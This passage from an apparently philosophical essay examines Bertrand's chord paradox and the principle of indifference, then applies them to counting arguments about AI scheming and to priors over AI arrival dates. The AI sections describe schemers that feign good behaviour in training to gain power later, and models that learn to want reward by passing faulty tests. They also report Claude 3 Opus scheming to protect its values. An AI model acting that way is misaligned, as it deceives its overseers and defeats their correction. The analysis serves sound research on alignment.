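Jaynes treats Bertrand's chord similarly. He imagines tossing a long straw onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. Bertrand did not specify which way the observer faces, how big the circle is or where it lies. Jaynes reasons that if the problem has a definite answer, the answer cannot depend on any of these. He calls this indifference between problems and thinks it is safer than indifference between events, because the wording of a problem determines which changes leave the problem the same.

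The observer's direction tells us only that the probability depends on the midpoint's distance from the centre. Size tells us more. Jaynes uses a differential equation here, but there is a shorter route. Take a circle of radius 1 and a smaller one of radius a with the same centre. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, and both chords have the same midpoint. Let F(r) be the probability that the midpoint of a chord of the large circle lies within r of the centre. Among the straws that cross the small circle, a fraction F(ab)/F(a) have midpoints within ab of the centre. For someone who sees only the small circle, these are the chords within a fraction b of its radius. If size is irrelevant, that fraction must equal F(b), so

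F(ab) = F(a) · F(b).

The solutions are F(r) = r^q for any positive q. A chord is longer than a side when r is less than 1/2, so the answer to Bertrand's question is (1/2)^q.

Random distances are the case q = 1 and random midpoints the case q = 2. Random endpoints do not belong to the family. With random endpoints, a third of the chords of the original circle are longer than a side of its inscribed equilateral triangle. But among the straws that also cross a concentric circle half as wide, 48 per cent form a chord of the smaller circle that is longer than a side of that circle's triangle.

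If the circle moves sideways by a distance b, a straw whose midpoint was at distance r and angle θ from the old centre lies at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new one. For a small range of distances and angles, the probability is proportional to r^(q−1) on the old circle and to |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) on the new one. Both expressions describe the same straws, so they must agree for every r and θ. This requires q = 1, which gives the answer 1/2. This is the marksman's argument again, because moving the circle shifts the distances of all parallel straws by the same amount.

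Jaynes argued that any distribution of chords other than the one he predicted would have to differ from one circle to the next, and that a person too clumsy to hit a given circle reliably is also too clumsy to produce such differences. He did not think that ignorance itself makes straws fall in any particular way. He and Charles Tyler tested the prediction by tossing broom straws, from a standing position, at a circle 5 inches across. They sorted the chords from 128 successful tosses into ten classes by length, and the lengths matched the prediction so closely that Jaynes called the misfit "embarrassingly low".

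A sample of this size is enough to tell the answers apart. On average, 64 of the 128 chords would be longer than a side of the inscribed triangle if the probability is 1/2, and about 43 if it is 1/3, a difference of nearly four standard deviations. The test is good evidence about tossed straws, but it is evidence about Bertrand's question only if tossing straws is a fair reading of "at random".

### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

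Shackel thinks that Bertrand's question does not justify Jaynes's condition on position. The condition compares the chords that a single straw makes in two different circles. Bertrand asked about a chord of one circle, and nothing in his question implies that the chord is part of a longer line that also cuts other circles. In Shackel's view, Jaynes has solved the problem of the straws but not the general problem.

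Drory supports this by applying Jaynes's own method to other procedures. In one, a straw is impaled on a dart. The dart lands inside the circle, and the thrower turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If the circle had been slightly to one side, the midpoint would have been the same spot on the floor, but the chord would have been different. When straws are thrown without a dart, as in Jaynes's procedure, the chord's line stays the same and the midpoint changes. For the dart, invariance under a change of position requires equal areas to have equal probabilities, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

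To get 1/3, Drory has an experimenter stand at the centre of the circle, spin a needle, walk to the circumference in the direction it points, and spin again for the direction of the chord. The problem does not specify which way she faces at either spin, so both angles must have uniform distributions. The circle's size and position impose no further condition, since the angles do not depend on its size and she has to know where it is before she starts.

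He also tried a version in which a falling object produces the chord directly, as it does with straws. He balanced a pointed stick on a randomly chosen point of the circumference and let it go. Out of 700 releases, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than a side of the inscribed triangle. The proportion was therefore 0.339. The symmetry argument for this procedure predicts 1/3, and Jaynes's answer would predict 1/2.

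A defender of Jaynes can say that Drory's symmetries have the same names as the original ones but are different. With the falling stick, for instance, we can compare only circles that pass through the point where the stick stands. Jaynes's condition covers every position, and a result he credits to Poincaré shows that only one distribution over the lines of the plane is unchanged by all shifts and rotations. This is a fair point, and it makes 1/2 the natural answer for anyone who thinks of a chord as part of a line. But Bertrand's wording also lets us think of a chord as a pair of points on the circumference.

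### Indifference among methods

If we do not know how someone chose the chord, one response is to be indifferent among the methods and average their answers, which Shackel calls meta-indifference. Averaging over infinitely many methods requires a measure on them, and he argues that no such measure is the natural one. Jaynes's family illustrates the problem. Suppose we know only that q lies between 0 and 2. If q is uniformly distributed, the average of (1/2)^q is 0.54. If (1/2)^q is itself uniformly distributed, between 1/4 and 1, the average is 0.625. The paradox therefore recurs when we apply indifference to the methods, and it would recur again if we applied indifference to the measures on them.

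Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi proposed an average of this sort in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014). They specify what someone is throwing, then average over all the ways of throwing it. This gives a probability of 1/2 for a stick, 1/3 for two pebbles that mark the ends of the chord, and 1/4 for one pebble that marks its midpoint. Shackel devoted a chapter of his 2024 book to criticising the proposal, and Sassoli de Bianchi replied in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026).

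The reply does answer the regress. Suppose we divide the possible positions of the stick into n cells of equal length. A weighting of the methods is indifferent, in his sense, if rearranging these cells makes no difference to it. Every cell then has the same average probability, and since the n averages add up to 1, each is 1/n. All indifferent weightings therefore give a uniform distribution and an answer of 1/2, so we do not have to choose among them. Neither of the two weightings of q above meets the condition.

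However, the condition depends on cells of equal length, which requires first deciding which quantity to measure. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no distribution can be invariant under both these rearrangements and arbitrary changes in interval lengths, and he concludes that the geometry has to come from a physical description of the thrown object. A companion paper, *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), states that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing". He has stopped the regress for someone who already knows that the object is a stick, but Shackel's complaint was about someone who does not know this.

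Replacing indifference with the maximum entropy principle does not seem to help either. Jaynes and others recommend this principle, which selects the distribution with the greatest entropy, roughly the most spread-out one that fits what we know. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that it handles the chord no better than indifference does and produces a new paradox. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, treat the chord as a proof that uniform probabilities need not be preserved when the same events are relabelled. This makes the conflict less mysterious but does not settle what to believe about the chord.

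Shackel concluded in 2007 that the chord refutes the general principle of indifference, but he now calls the principle a necessary truth. He argues that it makes no sense for two events to have different probabilities if we have no reason to discriminate between them. On this view, the chord is a paradox in the strict sense, an apparent derivation of a contradiction from a necessary truth. In his 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, he proposes to escape the paradox by limiting where the principle applies, using a more general principle about knowledge and belief to justify the limit. He describes this as a solution in Bertrand's spirit. It has a similar drawback, because ignorance alone no longer supplies a probability where the principle does not apply.

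## Priors from ignorance over AI goals and arrival dates

Writers on the future of AI often spread probability over possibilities they know little about, such as the goals a trained system might have or the year AI will reach some ability. A counting argument concludes that a kind of outcome is likely because most of the possible outcomes are of that kind. The best-known counting argument about AI concerns systems that behave well in training for ulterior reasons.

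### Carlsmith's counting argument

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Developers give these random starting values and then adjust them in many small steps to raise the network's score, or reward, on its training tasks. This procedure is a form of gradient descent. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, supposes that it yields a model that pursues goals and understands how its training works. He calls such a model a schemer if it performs well in training as a way to gain power later. The argument runs:

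1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. If the reward is for collecting gold coins, the model must want gold coins, something that almost always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, it has the same reason to perform well for now.
3. So there are more possible schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
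4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that performing well in training is a good way to gain power. Carlsmith thinks this is uncertain, partly because training may keep changing the model's goal anyway. The last step assumes that training is equally likely to produce each individual model, which is the principle of indifference applied to models. Carlsmith doubts this too, and he notes that the space of goals seems infinite, so saying there are "more" goals of one kind than another requires a measure.

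The probability we assign to an AI's goal can depend heavily on the measure we choose, as an invented case shows. Suppose 100 goals would each earn high reward, and the developers intended one of them. If all 100 are equally likely, the intended goal has a probability of 1 per cent. If we instead divide the possibilities into "the intended goal" and "some other goal", and treat these two as equally likely, its probability is 50 per cent. We could also favour simple goals by writing each goal in binary code and halving its weight for every extra digit. If the intended goal takes 12 digits, three others take 10 and the remaining 96 take 15, the intended goal has a probability of 4 per cent. If a different code shortens the intended goal to 7 digits and leaves the other lengths unchanged, its probability rises to 57 per cent.

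Keynes would reject the 50 per cent prior, because "some other goal" splits into 99 goals of the same form. But the intended goal may also split. "Help the user" could mean giving her what she asks for, what she would ask for if she knew more, or what is good for her, and there is no agreed point at which to stop dividing.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, compares counting arguments directly to Bertrand's chord. A reader objected that almost every way of spreading probability over possible minds gives very little to those that value human happiness. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, which is the regress that Shackel found in indifference among methods. The reader is right that most measures that ignore a specific goal give it little probability. But developers choose the data and the reward with the intended goal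 in mind, so such measures are a poor guide to what training produces.

### The parallel with overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize Carlsmith's argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay on the AI Optimists blog. They argue that the same reasoning predicts neural networks will nearly always overfit, fitting the training examples but failing on new ones.

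Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the training problems right can give any of the 19,999 answers to each remaining problem, so there are about 10^430,096,561 such functions. The fraction that get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute. If training drew one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but in practice such networks generalise.

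Networks can also overfit badly. When researchers rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples, the networks scored almost perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training does not produce such networks.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot infer "more likely" from "more numerous", and they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The addition example refutes indifference over functions, but it does not support so low a figure. If we can learn nothing about training from counting, a case against scheming needs separate evidence. They offer some briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it sees a real chance to escape.

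Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the "hazy counting argument", not on equal probabilities. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we can explain why training would avoid it. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we do not know which cuisine Bob prefers, the number of restaurants still seems to matter somewhat, even though it is tempting to spread probability over cuisines instead. Carlsmith compares schemers with three other kinds of model, so equal probability for each kind would give schemers 25 per cent. His overall estimate is also about 25 per cent, but he reaches it by weighing many considerations.

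Belrose and Pope answer that a hazy argument for overfitting would have sounded just as good. That is true, but giving overfitting substantial weight would have been reasonable before anyone had seen how large networks behave. The hazy argument can justify taking scheming seriously while evidence is scarce. Carlsmith still needs to know whether training works against schemers as a class before he can turn the argument into a probability. He thinks it may, because the extra reasoning a schemer has to do about when to behave well could reduce its reward.

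He also shows how quickly training could overcome a large imbalance in numbers. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps would be enough to offset the imbalance. He roughly estimates that a very large training run may take more than a million steps.

### Goals, behaviour and parameters

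Huemer applies indifference only to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation, which might seem to justify assigning probabilities by counting goals. Suppose one part of a model stores its goal and the rest computes how to achieve it. The goal then explains the behaviour, so Huemer would allow equal probabilities for goals but not for behaviours. The parallel with overfitting would fail, because the functions in the addition example are behaviours.

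Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's view, but they argue that even on that view the Principle of Indifference would not apply to goals, because behaviour is more basic than goals. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that we attribute a goal to it afterwards to summarise what it does.

This isn't true of every possible system, since a chess program that scores positions and picks the move with the best score has an explicit aim, which explains its moves. But even if a trained network has an explicit goal, that goal results from training, which begins with random parameters and a body of data. Under Huemer's restriction, it therefore seems that we should apply the principle to the parameters rather than to goals, whichever view of goals is right.

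Some readers of the essay, among them the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that a proper counting argument should count parameter settings. Many settings produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours have more settings than complicated ones. Imagine a memory of 20 binary digits. A rule that takes 5 digits to write leaves 15 free, so 2^15 = 32,768 settings contain it. A rule that takes 15 digits leaves 5 free, so only 32 settings contain it. Giving every setting equal probability therefore favours simple rules, and addition is much simpler than a list of unrelated answers. So this count need not predict overfitting. The simplicity weights in the invented case also come from this count.

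Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested how well such a count predicts the results of training. They used small networks in which each parameter is either +1 or −1, so the number of settings is finite. Among the settings that classify every training image correctly, they estimated the most common accuracy on new images and compared it with the accuracy that gradient descent achieves. For one network and a set of handwritten digits, the results were:

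| Training images | Most common accuracy among settings that fit | Accuracy after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the typical setting that fits the training data does generalise. Gradient descent does better still, so it does not simply draw one of these settings at random. Its advantage shrank with more data in most of the cases tested, but the networks were tiny, and the experiment measured accuracy, not goals.

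With ordinary parameters, which can take any value in a range, the count again requires a measure. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that the ordinary volume of a set of similar networks can be infinite, because some parameters have no effect on behaviour. They therefore measured volume using the probability distribution from which developers draw the parameters' starting values. By this measure, the chance of drawing a particular small language model, or a close neighbour that behaves almost identically, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Networks trained to fail on new data had smaller volumes than normal ones, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but they call for more research before accepting any specific version of the hypothesis.

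The starting distribution is a fact about training and does not come from anyone's ignorance. The probability that training produces a given behaviour is roughly the share of starting values that lead to it. Scherlis and Belrose propose to estimate this share in future work. Their approach is similar to von Kries's, who traced a die's throw back to its initial states. Anyone who counts parameter settings to argue for scheming would have to trace goals back to starting values in the same way, and would also need a way to tell which settings make a model a schemer.

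### Bad goals without a counting argument

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes a similar complaint about the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comparing its reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare to arise by chance. Gyges argues that in both cases the process does not search at random, but still accepts that incautious developers could cause a disaster.

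That concession is right, because training can produce a bad goal without drawing goals at random. One comment on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Both versions allowed the same number of possible goals, so the difference must come from the data.

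*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats the number of possible goals of each kind as one of several influences on the starting odds, alongside simplicity, the speed of the reasoning a goal requires, and what the model has learned from human text. It combines these with selection, in which a motive gains influence if the behaviour it causes earns reward. If a coding model also earns reward for passing faulty tests, wanting the reward earns more of it than wanting what the developers intended. This is a reason to expect an unintended goal even if very few of the possible goals are unintended.

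The same post reports that Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus rarely schemes, but has done so in some contexts to protect values concerning animal welfare and harmlessness. This is evidence that scheming can occur, but it does little to support the counting argument. Those values are common in human writing and in what developers ask of models, so they do not look like a random draw from all possible goals.

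### An arrival date on three scales

Forecasts of when AI will reach an ability raise the same problem for continuous quantities. In another invented case, we know that a milestone will arrive within 20 years. Over that period, training compute, the number of operations used in the largest training run, grows from 10^27 to 10^33. It grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year for the first 5 years, reaching 10^30, and by 0.2 a year for the next 15.

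| Uniform distribution over | Probability of arrival in the first 5 years | Time at which arrival becomes as likely as not | Probability of arrival in years 5 to 10, if it has not come by year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1/4 | 10 years | 1/3 |
| Orders of magnitude of compute | 1/2 | 5 years | 1/3 |
| Raw compute | about 1/1000 | 18.5 years | about 1/110 |

The three rows measure the same 20 years by different quantities. The third looks the least reasonable, since it puts 90 per cent of the probability on the last 5 years merely because compute increases most in absolute terms then. The second is log-uniform in compute, so it does not depend on the unit used to count operations, but that does not show that we should use compute instead of years.

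The last column shows the effect of learning that the milestone has not come by year 5. From then on, the first two priors agree completely, because each year adds the same number of orders of magnitude of compute. The third prior still gives a very different answer.

### Davidson's report of 2021

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately used little information: how much effort had gone into AI since the field began in 1956, and the fact that nobody had yet built AGI.

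Davidson first tried Laplace's rule of succession, treating each year of research as a trial. After 64 failures, the probability of 16 more is 65/81, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 20 per cent. He rejected this approach because the rule implies that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research. If each month is a trial instead, the implied chance for the first year rises to 12/13, although the probability of AGI by 2036 is still 20 per cent.

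Davidson instead chose the probability of success on the first trial by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies. If that probability is 1/X and the rest of Laplace's method stays the same, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/(X + 79). Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Davidson favoured values of X from 100 to 1,000, which give chances from about 9 down to 1.5 per cent. His central choice of 300 gives 4 per cent.

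The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson considered defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the compute used for the largest systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so the period up to 2036 would contain many more trials than if each calendar year counted as one. His central figure rose from 4 per cent with calendar years to 8 with researcher-years and 15 with compute.

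To combine these, he gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30 per cent, left 10 per cent for AGI being impossible, and updated the weights on the failure to build AGI so far. This produced his overall figure of 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent. He set the initial weights by intuition, and dividing them equally among the three definitions looks much like applying the principle of indifference to methods.

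Davidson's report is now mainly of historical interest. Its method counts every year without AGI equally as a failure, whether programs learned that year to play chess or to write most of a company's code. Davidson offered the result as a starting point that other evidence could change. Many forecasters now start from measured abilities. In 2025, for example, the evaluation group METR measured software tasks by how long they take human professionals, and found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

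Predicting a date from such a trend still requires a judgement about how long a task AI must be able to complete to reach the milestone. Suppose we know only that the task would take a human between 1 and 100 months. The probability that it would take at most 10 months is 1/11 if we assume a uniform distribution over months, and 1/2 if we assume one over the logarithm of months. This choice affects the predicted date less than it would without the trend, because a task length that doubles every seven months grows from 1 month to 100 in less than four years.

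### How far evidence reduces the influence of the prior

A reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* pointed out that people who start with different ones of Bertrand's three distributions will come to agree about a particular chord, given enough data about it. Davidson's formula shows how slowly this can happen. Before any failures, first-trial probabilities of 1/2 and 1/300 give 94 and 5 per cent chances of success within the next 16 years, a ratio of about 19. After 64 years of failure, the chances for the next 16 years are 20 and 4 per cent, a ratio of about 5. The two figures would come within 30 per cent of each other only after roughly a thousand years of failure.

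With goals, the amount of evidence matters less than whether it distinguishes between the possibilities. In the invented case of 100 goals, suppose a test result is 99 times as likely if the model has the intended goal as if it has any other. A prior of 1 per cent then rises to 50 per cent, and a prior of 50 per cent rises to 99 per cent. But all 100 goals lead to high reward in training, so high reward changes neither prior, however long training continues.
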